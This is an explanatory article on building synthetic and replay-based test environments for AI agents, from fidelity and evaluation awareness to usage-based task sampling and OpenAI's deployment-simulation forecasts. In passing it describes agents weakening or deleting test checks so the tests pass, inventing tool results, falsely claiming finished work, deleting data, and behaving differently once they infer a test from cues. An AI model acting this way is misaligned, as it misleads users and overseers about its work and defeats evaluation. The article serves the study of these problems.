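# Synthetic test environments for AI agents modelled on real product use

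## What a synthetic product environment contains

An AI agent is a language model that does a job over many steps by calling tools. It might read a file, run a command and use the result to choose its next action. Companies sell agents for coding, customer service and office work, and they want to know how a new model will behave in those products before they release it. Much of their evidence comes from synthetic environments, which stand in for the product during a test. Testers write these environments by hand, have another model invent them, or build them from records of how people have used the product.

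*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an agentic environment as a dynamic system that simulates a real-world scenario and that a model can interact with. It treats the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. This process has states *s*, actions *a*, a transition rule P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward. Partial observability matters for products because the agent sees messages and command output, never the full state of a company's systems, and has to choose its next action from the history of what it has seen.

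### One workflow and its parts

A programmer using a coding assistant in a company's repository, which stores its code and the code's history, might type, "invoice rounding test is red since yesterday, can you fix it?" The assistant searches the code, runs the test, reads the error, edits a function, runs the test again and reports back. A tester who wants to reproduce this interaction needs a task, a scaffold, tools, permissions, stored state, a user and a grader.

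Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The programmer's message supplies only the input, so the tester has to define what counts as a good fix. Each attempt at the task is a trial, and testers usually run several because a model's output varies from run to run.

The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions), the list of tools, the permissions and various automatic messages. It also runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic points out that any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. Strictly speaking, a test of the same model in a different scaffold is therefore a test of a different product.

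Our assistant has tools for searching, reading and editing files and for running shell commands. A copy of each tool has to match both the description the model reads and the tool's behaviour when the model calls it.

Permissions are easy to copy incorrectly. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, manual mode requires the user's approval for most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Other modes allow edits in the working directory without asking, block edits until the user approves a plan, have a second model review actions, or skip nearly all approval prompts. The mode determines whether the agent needs approval before it acts, while a separate sandbox limits what a command can access once it runs. The program enforces both. According to Anthropic's permission rules, instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows. An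 environment that copies the instruction "do not touch the production database" without the access restriction behind it is therefore more permissive than the product. The default permissions also depend on how Claude Code is started. When a script starts it without a user present and sets no permission mode, the program denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or an approval program allows it. An interactive session now starts by default in the mode where a second model reviews actions.

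Stored state is everything the agent's actions can read or change, including files, half-finished edits, installed packages, databases, and remote services. The user writes the request, answers questions, approves or refuses commands, and sometimes interrupts. In a synthetic environment, another language model, called a user simulator, often plays the user.

The last component is the grader, which scores the run. It may be a program, a language model with a written rubric, or a person. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of a trial, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. If our assistant reports that a test now passes, that report is part of the transcript, while whether the test actually passes is part of the outcome. A grader that looks only at the outcome can score a bad run as a success, because an agent can also make a test pass by deleting the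 line that checks the answer.

### What telemetry records and leaves out

Telemetry is the record a product keeps of its use. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Code, for example, a company that uses the assistant can export events to its own systems, but most of the content is left out unless an administrator chooses to include it.

| Part | What the export records | What it leaves out, or includes only on request |
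|---|---|---|
| Task | Time and length of each prompt | The text of the prompt (on request); what would count as a good result |
| Scaffold | Model, effort level, token counts, cost | The system prompt (on request) |
| Tools | Success or failure, duration, error category, size of input and result | Arguments and results (on request, with size limits) |
| Permissions | Accept or reject; whether a person, a script or the configuration decided; the mode in force | The particular rule or setting that refused a call |
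| Stored state | Identifier and branch of a commit the agent makes (on request) | Files the agent never opened, databases, remote services |
| User | Active time; answers to permission prompts | The person's purpose; what they read or did outside the assistant |
| Grader | Accepted edits, commits and pull requests, as rough substitutes | Whether the fix was correct |

Even the fullest logging setting, which records each request to the model and each response, redacts the model's extended reasoning. Developers can keep more complete records of their own services. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), graders had the models' full reasoning when checking for misaligned behaviour.

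However much content a log records, it contains only the replies to the actions one agent took. The more a new model's actions differ from those, the less of its session the log covers. For example, if the old model opened the file containing the rounding function and the new model instead queries the exchange-rate service, the log has no reply to that query.

### Why developers do not simply use live systems

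Williams and colleagues warn that an unreleased model given the real repository and services could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes during the test, which are the harms the test is supposed to forecast. In the invoice example, the new assistant might push a broken commit or paste a customer's record into a public bug report. The researchers also note that rebuilding the exact outside state instead can be infeasible in practice. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, adds that one agent session can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of the repository, network responses and temporary failures.

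Live systems also change over time. By the time the tester arrives, a colleague has repaired the rounding test and the package server offers a newer library. Two models tested a day apart face different problems, which makes their results hard to compare. Li and colleagues list this irreproducibility alongside cost, safety and privacy as reasons to simulate.

Companies run live experiments in which some customers get the new version and others the old. These measure the outcome directly, but they expose customers to any faults in the new version. Hand-written cases avoid that risk but cover only the situations that someone thought to write down. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, puts simulation between the two when testing its customer-service agents. New versions that pass the simulated conversations go on to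 a live experiment. The simulation uses synthetic tool results in place of the bank's own backend software, so it does not test that software.

### From recorded to invented

Testers differ in how much of the environment they take from records and how much they make up. Four approaches fall along this range.

Replaying real conversations is at the recorded end. The tester keeps a conversation up to a chosen user message, removes the rest, and has the new model write the next response. The kept part is called the prefix, and generating a new continuation is called resampling. Deployment simulation does this with a representative set of conversations to forecast how an unreleased model will behave. In our example, the programmer's message, the system prompt and any earlier exchange are real, and only the reply is new.

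Replay becomes difficult once the reply includes a tool call. One remedy is to keep the real session and have a language model simulate the tools by writing the result each call would have returned. The simulator may be given the original session and a copy of the repository to consult. The session is still real up to the first call, but from then on the agent may be reading invented output.

Some environments contain working copies of applications, such as a code host, an issue tracker or a shop, which the tester builds or installs. Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a set of browser tasks in which the grader can check the backend to confirm that the agent placed an order and did not just reach a confirmation page. The software keeps the state consistent, but the accounts, tickets and orders in it may all be fabricated.

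In the most invented environments, a model writes everything. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how this works in Petri, an automated testing tool. One model, the auditor, receives a description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. It then writes the system prompt, defines the tools, writes the user's messages and makes up the result of every tool call by the target, the model under test. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try another approach, which no real user of a coding assistant can do to quite the same effect.

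Real projects mix these. Souly and colleagues kept Petri's auditor but gave it a fixed system prompt and tool set that they reverse-engineered from Claude Code's traffic. Nubank's simulation uses the bank's real agent and tool definitions with invented customers and tool results.

Environments also differ in how they produce responses. Li and colleagues call an environment symbolic if it uses explicit rules or code, and neural if it uses a trained model. A language model can respond to any request, including those that developers haven't written code to handle, but unlike code, it may contradict itself ten calls later. Alcobaça and colleagues therefore require that a record the agent looks up twice stay the same unless some action has changed it.

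### Three senses of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a synthetic environment matches real use. An environment can work and still have low fidelity because, as Li and colleagues note, a task can run without error in a simulator whose software or users behave unlike the real ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also treats the match between simulation and deployment as a separate validity problem. Testers use "fidelity" to mean three different things and do not always say which they mean.

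- **Input fidelity:** what the agent receives at the outset looks like what it would receive in use. This includes the request, the system prompt, the tool list and the files.
- **Response fidelity:** when the agent acts, the environment answers as the real one would, with the same results, delays and failures.
- **Behavioural fidelity:** the agent does in the test what it would do in the product.

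Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, express the behavioural sense as a formula borrowed from robotics:

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Here π is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), ψₛ is some measure of its behaviour in simulation, and ψᵣ is the same measure in reality. If an assistant weakens the failing test instead of repairing the code in 4% of simulated sessions and 1% of real ones, the gap is three percentage points. Liu and colleagues trace such gaps to several sources. Input fidelity suffers when the simulation leaves out the typing errors and variety of languages in real requests, or the near-duplicates in real tool lists. Response fidelity suffers when it leaves out the timeouts and partial answers of real services. The grader can also add a gap if it scores only accuracy when the product's owner also cares about delay and computing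 cost.

The invoice example shows how an environment can be realistic in one sense but not another. One environment might replay the programmer's session word for word but have a tool simulator with no access to the repository answer the test command. If the simulator writes a believable error message about line 212 of a 90-line file, the agent ends up debugging code that does not exist, even though the inputs were authentic. Another environment might load the real repository into an isolated machine, so that every command returns what it should, but replace the programmer's one-line complaint with a tidy paragraph that names the function, the expected result and the conditions for success. The responses are faithful, but the agent no longer has to work out what the person wanted.

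Behaviour is harder to separate from the other two. If every token of input and response matched the real case, the same model with the same settings would behave as it does in use, because it would have no other information. No environment matches that closely, and even a small difference can change what the agent does. For example, the commit history might give every author an email address at example.com. A human reviewer might miss this, but an agent that takes it as a sign of a test might repair the code carefully when it would have weakened the check in the product. A judge's failure to tell synthetic transcripts from real ones, which the realism win rate measures, therefore does not show how the agent would have behaved in the product.

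An agent can also behave as it does in real use when the environment's inputs and responses are crude. For example, an assistant may be as likely to rerun the tests before reporting success in a toy repository of three files as in a real one. That would establish fidelity for only one habit of one model, and another model or habit could show a wide gap. How much fidelity a tester needs also depends on the purpose. Alcobaça and colleagues want to know whether a candidate is better or worse than the current agent, and they argue that the simulation need not reproduce production figures exactly for this purpose. Forecasting how often something will go wrong after release requires more fidelity, including a realistic mix of tasks.

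### Evaluation awareness

A model may infer from the example.com address that it is in a test, a difficulty that most other kinds of testing do not have. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) starts from the general assumption behind benchmarks, that behaviour in a test is informative about behaviour in deployment. This assumption can fail if a model changes its response because it has inferred that it is being tested.

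Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is in a test. The two need different measurements. Souly and colleagues measure the ability by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from an evaluation. They measure the tendency by searching the model's reasoning and output for unprompted mentions of testing. Awareness stated this way is called verbalised.

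A model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues distinguish what a model says from what it represents internally, which researchers estimate from activity inside the network. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes research that uses a behavioural sign instead. The researchers look for cases in which the model writes type hints, which are optional labels in program code, but does not mention a test. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so a change in behaviour needs separate evidence.

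Souly and colleagues also separate two causes of suspicion. Environment-driven awareness comes from artificial surroundings, such as a user who never makes a typo, a tool result that looks made up, or a tool that offers exactly the temptation the scenario needs. Task-driven awareness comes from what the tester asks the model to do. A request to fix a rounding test raises little suspicion, but a request to retrain the model's own successor so that it reports less wrongdoing might raise some, even if the files and the user are convincing.

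Better engineering can reduce the suspicion that a test environment raises in a model. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion raised by the task itself may be unavoidable, because many of the risks that worry evaluators arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so a well-informed model could reasonably doubt that such a request is real. They add that if the same tasks occur in deployment in the same proportions, the same suspicion would arise there too, and the test would still represent use fairly.

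A tester can hold the task constant to find out whether the task or its surroundings make a session look like a test. Souly and colleagues took records of their own institute's use of Claude Code, had a language model summarise each session into a task, and ran those tasks in the synthetic environment. Because the real and synthetic sessions both involve ordinary work, a difference in how test-like they appear points to the surroundings. This comparison is not possible for work that nobody yet gives to an agent, because no real sessions exist.

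## Usage records as the source of test tasks

To get realistic tasks, Souly and colleagues had a language model summarise each of their institute's Claude Code sessions. A company whose agent handles millions of sessions has to choose which ones to imitate, so it needs a task taxonomy, which lists the kinds of work people use the product for and each kind's share of traffic.

### From sessions to a taxonomy

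*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose. Language models read the conversations and produce summaries and counts, so analysts can see patterns without reading anyone's messages. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, the company now calls the system Anthropic Insights and has since run it on Claude Code sessions as well as chats.

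The analyst begins by drawing a random sample and has to decide what counts as one item, such as a session or a tool call. *TraceLab* (2026) studied 4,265 logged sessions from two coding assistants, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Codex accounts for 37% of the sessions but 67% of the tool calls, because its average session contains more than three times as many calls as Claude Code's. A sample of tool calls would therefore contain a much larger share of Codex use than a sample of sessions. The analyst also has to separate people's messages from automatic ones. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) that advanced users have agents start further agent sessions. The "user" messages in those sessions come from a model and may look the same in the log as messages typed by a person.

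Next, the system extracts attributes, which Anthropic calls facets, from each session. A program can count the messages, the tools called and the minutes elapsed. A language model answers questions that require reading, such as what the person wanted, what field the work belongs to and whether it succeeded. Clio removes identifying details in this step by instructing the model to leave private information out of its answers. The programmer's session from the previous section might become "fix a failing test in billing software", without the company's name or its customers' records.

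The summaries then have to be grouped. Clio converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and applies a standard method called k-means. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the method looks for *k* centres that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of session *i*, and μ_c(i) is the centre of its cluster. The algorithm assigns every session to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. For large datasets, *k* can be in the thousands. Tamkin and colleagues describe the types of conversation as a continuum, so the method draws boundaries even where there are no clear gaps in the data.

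A model then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model audits the remaining descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from the system's output, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum cluster size and describes an auditor that grades privacy from 1 to 5. Finally, Clio sorts the clusters into a hierarchy. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat, a public collection of chats, in which a user wrote, "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The summary describes a request for help reducing GPU consumption when fine-tuning a language model. The lowest-level cluster is about technical guidance on language models, and the highest is "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which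 is too broad to be useful to a tester.

In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, assuming each was about 1,000 tokens long. Agent sessions are usually much longer, so they cost more to process.

### Checking the labels

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats on known topics. Clio placed 94% of them in the right high-level category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers also reviewed samples from each stage by hand and found that roughly 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description.

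These checks covered chat topics, and agent sessions are harder to check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct, so it compares the model's labels with telemetry instead. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show added or deleted lines. This comparison catches gross errors, but it can't distinguish a repair from a new feature, since both change code.

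Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers added further checks. METR designed a study of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations and received only grouped results. It first tried its questions on WildChat, where it could see the output. Anthropic staff then read every cluster description from the real run and redacted or removed 1.8% of the clusters, which covered about 3% of the conversations.

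In its appendix to the pilot report (2026), Anthropic warns that a model asked what went wrong in each conversation will find a fault in all of them unless it can answer "nothing". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, and a conversation about several topics goes into only one cluster. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains. A tester can do the same by finding task types through clustering and then setting their weights with a separate classifier.

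### What published records show

Anthropic's coding study sorts each session from October 2025 to April 2026 into one of nine kinds of work. Fixing broken code made up 26% of sessions and writing new code 25%. Operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, made up 17%. Planning or exploring made up 14%, analyzing data or writing prose 13%, and testing code or directing other agents the remaining 5%.

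*SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of coding sessions that developers agreed to share, shows a different mix of requests. The most common specific request is to understand existing code (18.2%), followed by operations in the version-control program git (12.6%), debugging (12.1%) and creating code (12.1%). Another 31.5% fall under "other". The two sources cover different populations, and *SWE-chat* classifies individual prompts while Anthropic classifies whole sessions. A session devoted to one repair may include several questions about how the code works. A tester who copies the mix of prompts but treats each prompt as a complete task will end up with too many questions and too few repairs.

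Session length varies widely. In Anthropic's data, a typical session has about four exchanges, and each prompt sets off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Sessions in *TraceLab* average 101 tool calls, but the reported points in the distribution range from 8 to 1,438, so a small number of very long sessions raise the average. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also found that, among the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code works before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. A test suite of ten-step tasks would miss problems that appear only after an hour of work, when edits have accumulated and the agent has lost track of some of its instructions.

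The length of a session also depends on the user. Anthropic had a model rate each person's apparent expertise in the task. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in typical novice sessions, and to about twelve actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The specification for a realistic session therefore needs to include the user's expertise as well as the task type.

More than 45% of the tool calls in *SWE-chat* are shell commands, mostly for handling files and git. File reads, edits and text searches make up much of the rest. Agents usually read and search before they modify anything. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent hands at least one task to a subagent (a second agent that works on part of the job), and in 28% it invokes a skill (a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of work). An environment with only search and edit tools therefore leaves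 out much of what these agents do.

A taxonomy of coding work doesn't carry over to other products, even those from the same company. The Decoder reports on Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million sessions with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, from May 2026. Business operations and text-based work made up about half of the use, and software development only a small share.

### Drawing the test set

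Clio sorts sessions into clusters, each with a description and a count, but someone still has to turn these into tests. A developer with permission to read the underlying sessions can sample some from each cluster and rebuild them as test tasks. Outsiders see only the descriptions and counts, so they have to write tasks that fit the descriptions.

A test set with the same mix of tasks as real use contains few examples of uncommon work. Suppose 1% of an agent's sessions are database migrations, in which a mistake can destroy data. A proportional test of 1,000 tasks includes ten of them. If the agent has a 10% chance of failing each migration, there is a 35% chance that all ten succeed and the tester sees no problem.

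Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the traffic into task types, called strata, and deciding separately how many tasks to draw from each. Here the tester raises migrations to 20% of the test:

| | Migrations | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| Tasks in the test | 200 | 800 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 1% |
| Failures in the test | 20 | 8 |
| Weight per task | 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.80 = 1.2375 |

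The raw failure rate is 28 out of 1,000, or 2.8%. It describes the test set and would be a poor forecast for the product, because migrations are twenty times as common in the test as in use. To estimate the rate in use, the tester multiplies each type's failure rate p_h by its share of traffic W_h and adds the results:

p = Σ_h W_h p_h = (0.01 × 10%) + (0.99 × 1%) = 0.1% + 0.99% = 1.09%

Weighting the individual failures gives the same answer: (20 × 0.05 + 8 × 1.2375) / 1,000 = 1.09%.

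Increasing the number of migrations in the test from ten to 200 reduces the standard error of their failure rate from 9.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself, to 2.1 points. The standard error of the overall failure rate grows only from 0.33 to 0.35 points, because the test still has 800 ordinary tasks. Both failure rates are worth publishing, since a 10% failure rate on migrations may determine whether the agent should perform them at all, and it is not visible in the overall rate of 1.09%.

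The accuracy of the estimate depends on the weights. If migrations are really 3% of traffic rather than 1%, the same test results imply an overall failure rate of 1.27%. Because cluster sizes are unstable, a tester who takes the 1% from a single clustering run adds an error that adding more test tasks will not remove.

### What the records leave out

Reweighting corrects for the tester's choices about what to oversample, but it can't restore sessions that never entered the sample. Tamkin and colleagues excluded all business customers and everyone who reached the model through the API, the interface other companies' software uses. METR's sample came from people on consumer plans who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The programmer with the failing invoice test probably works under a business contract, and so would appear in neither sample. Anthropic's coding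 study includes only interactive sessions, though Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive sessions, such as those started by scripts, are a substantial share of activity.

Missing attachments leave a similar but smaller gap. If the record keeps the message "why doesn't this total match?" but not the spreadsheet that came with it, the tester has to invent a spreadsheet or leave the task out. Leaving such tasks out biases the test towards requests that make sense on their own.

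Some developers can't use the content of their traffic. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, note that capturing it in full generally requires users' explicit consent. They instead recorded agents working on public benchmarks. To check how well these represented real work, they compared the lengths of requests and replies with those in about 2.2 million requests to a deployed model, for which they had only counts. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and is 0 when they are identical. No single benchmark matched the real workload. The closest, a set of hardware-design tasks, scored 0.135 for input length and 0.044 for output length. WEKA, a public set of traces recorded elsewhere, scored 0.223 and 0.212. The comparison requires no private text,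 but workloads with the same lengths can contain different tasks.

Privacy filters remove some of the detail that would make a test realistic. In the GPU example, the summary left out the user's broken grammar and the name of the function they were calling, so a tester who writes a task from it will probably produce a fluent, general question. The minimum cluster size also removes work that only a few people do, such as maintaining one company's internal tool. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Tests for those cases have to come from other sources, such as incident reports or a specialist's judgement.

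Stricter privacy protections will probably make the cluster descriptions blander and less useful to testers. Anthropic gave the clusters from its pilot to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive wording in the cluster's description. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially and keep distinctive phrasing out of the descriptions.

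The hardest gap to fill in usage records is work that people don't yet give to agents. Users learn what a product does badly and stop asking for it, so the logs reflect what people asked of the old model. A new model that succeeds at harder work will attract requests unlike any in the sample. Anthropic estimates that the market value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% over the seven months it studied, and part of that growth may come from work that people wouldn't previously have given to an agent. Abandoned sessions partly fill this gap because they show what users wanted and failed to get, but testers lose that evidence if they keep only successful sessions, which are easier to grade.

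Even a complete sample goes out of date. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Suppose an agent fails at 6% of repairs and 2% of everything else. Its expected failure rate is 3.3% with the October shares as weights and 2.8% with the April shares, although the agent has not changed. Use also varies within the week. Anthropic (2026) reports in its June economic index that backend architecture and API debugging are among the Claude Code tasks that fall most at weekends, while the design of AI agents is among those that rise most. A sample should therefore cover whole weeks, and the tester should update the weights even when the tasks stay the same.

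### Public substitutes

Researchers outside the companies have to rely on published conversations. The main collections differ in age, how users consented, and how much tool use they contain.

| Collection | Age | Consent | Tool content |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | Users opted in, in return for free access to a chatbot | Very little; mostly short chats |
| ShareChat | Published in 2026 | Users shared their chats | Chats, not agent sessions |
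| DataClaw | Published in 2026; includes sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 | Developers donated their sessions | Coding sessions from several scaffolds |
| SpecStory exports | September 2024 to April 2026 | Researchers collected files already public on GitHub | Prompts, replies and tool calls |
| SWE-chat | January to April 2026 | Developers opted in | Command-line coding sessions with tool calls |

WildChat has about a million conversations and the clearest consent, but its users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. They could still use WildChat to forecast ordinary chat failures, but their errors were far larger for agent-related behaviour. WildChat's mix of tasks is also unusual.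 Tamkin and colleagues noticed many requests to write prompts for image generators.

The coding collections are much closer to agent products. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines the last two collections in the table into 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. About 72% come from SpecStory, a tool that saves a developer's agent conversations as files in the project. The researchers found these files by searching GitHub, where developers had published them without necessarily agreeing to take part in research. *SWE-chat* has stronger consent but covers only 198 repositories. Both collections come from public repositories, so sessions inside a bank or a hospital are likely to be missing.

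The way researchers select donated sessions can also bias the sample. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) drew most of their real agent sessions from DataClaw and spread the sample across projects, scaffolds and model families. They deliberately included a group in which the agent had misbehaved, for example by deleting data, so the failure rate in their collection does not estimate the rate in real use. They also found that the choice of model writing the agent's side of a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in judges' scores of how much the conversation looked like a test. A collection dominated by one company's models would therefore carry that company's style into any test that keeps the recorded replies.

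The logs on a developer's own machine are often more detailed than the telemetry a company exports. According to *TraceLab*, both Claude Code and Codex save each session locally by default, including the tools called, their full arguments and the time of every event. They also save the model's reasoning, but in encrypted form, so a donated session shows the agent's actions but not the reasoning behind them.

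### Mining capabilities and building environments for them

Testers can also extract skills, which are more general than tasks, from recorded sessions. In *MintAct*, a project that Apple published in September 2026, Gao, Tian and colleagues do this and have coding agents build new environments around the skills. The team uses these environments to train and test small models that operate phones and computers from screenshots.

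Mining the usage records takes two passes. First, a frontier model reads each recorded trajectory and lists the capabilities it involves, such as scrolling a list. This list is deliberately too long, so that few capabilities are missed. A second pass merges synonyms and groups the rest into broader skills such as filling in forms or setting reminders. For each group, a coding agent copies one of four base operating systems, built as web pages, and adapts it. For example, it might add a checkout process to a shop app. The agent also writes tasks of graded difficulty and revises the result until the tasks are solvable. Each environment starts with the contacts, messages and photos of an invented person. Gao and colleagues trained on about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 environments and held back entire groups of capabilities for testing.

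The trajectories described as real usage traces come from three research datasets, two for phones and one for desktops. The mix of skills therefore depends partly on how other researchers assembled those datasets, and may differ from what a phone maker would see in its own telemetry. Requiring every task to be solvable is sensible for training, but it excludes situations in which a good agent should report that it can't do what the user asked.

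Some of the skills did transfer. Training an 8-billion-parameter model only in the synthetic environments raised its score from 47.6 to 60.3 on AndroidWorld, which runs on an Android emulator, and from 33.9 to 38.6 on OSWorld-Verified, which uses desktop software in virtual machines. Another version of the model had already learned from recorded work in those two settings. The same synthetic training raised that version's score on held-out synthetic desktop tasks from 50.0 to 66.4 but lowered its OSWorld-Verified score from 42.6 to 39.4, so a tester with only the synthetic score would have reported a large improvement in desktop work.

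## Replaying real conversations and checking the forecast after release

When a tester uses a test score to predict how often a behaviour will occur in the product, the developer can check that forecast against real use. Deployment simulation, a method Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published in June 2026, ends with this check. The method generates new replies to the opening parts of recorded conversations, so nobody has to rewrite the conversations as tasks.

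Three of the researchers had published an earlier version in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the test report released with that model, the earlier version could predict whether a behaviour would become far more common. Nearly all the checked forecasts concern ChatGPT, whose models also call tools such as a web browser. There is much less evidence for coding agents.

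### The five steps

Suppose a product now runs on model *Y*, and the developer wants to replace it with a candidate, *X*.

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y* and keeps the prefix that ends with each message.
2. *X* writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close to the product's as the developer can make them.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
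4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader for each item and counts how often the graders flag *X*'s replies. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with *X* and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues want to predict r_c(*X*), the rate at which model *X* shows a behaviour *c* in its own deployment. Their forecast is r_c(*X* → *Y*), the rate at which *X* shows the behaviour when it continues prefixes from model *Y*'s conversations. The developer has to choose the graders before release and keep them unchanged afterwards, because switching to a stricter grader would make the model look worse.

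In the last step, the developer learns three things, in order of increasing difficulty: whether the audit missed a new kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rate was to the real one.

### The study of four GPT-5 releases

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers forecast the behaviour of each of the three later models from conversations with its predecessor.

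They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation.

The sample includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and leaves out business customers, OpenAI employees, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It also excludes Codex and software that reaches the models through the API, so the programmer with the failing invoice test would be missing from this sample too.

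The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first keeps every rate the same as the previous model's. The second uses a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already reports in its system cards, drawn from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content and none of the dishonest behaviours.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, since those models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed their predictions and planned analysis in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team first looked at the outcomes. The main results for GPT-5.4 use these April predictions.

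### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which problems will get worse. The simulation and the difficult prompts each predicted the direction of change for nine categories in three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. When Williams and colleagues included the categories that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

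The comparison covers only thirteen cases, and three of the six misses by the difficult-prompt baseline have the same cause. No model in the series failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so the baseline predicted no change each time, which the researchers count as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation gets nine of ten right and the baseline seven. The only large change the simulation missed was in sexual content, and the baseline missed it too. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

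Four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4 and depend on the April revision. The figures OpenAI published in the system card before that revision pointed the wrong way in three of the four:

| Category | Before release: GPT-5.2, then forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured later: GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate | 27.1 → 20.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 5.0 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
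| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 → 22.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |

All rates are per 100,000 replies. The two columns give different rates for GPT-5.2 in three of the four rows, so some of the disagreement comes from measurement. The card also compares a rate for GPT-5.2 with a simulated one for GPT-5.4, so any error in the simulation looks like a difference between the models. The real rates measured later were higher than OpenAI's estimates in ten of the eleven disallowed-content categories. OpenAI had expected them to be lower, because the simulation leaves out the product's other safety systems.

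OpenAI used these first estimates mainly to look for large increases and did not present them as precise. Still, they are the only GPT-5.4 forecasts in the study that could have informed the release decision. The success of the April predictions shows that an improved simulation can forecast well with the same kind of data.

### Measuring the size of an error

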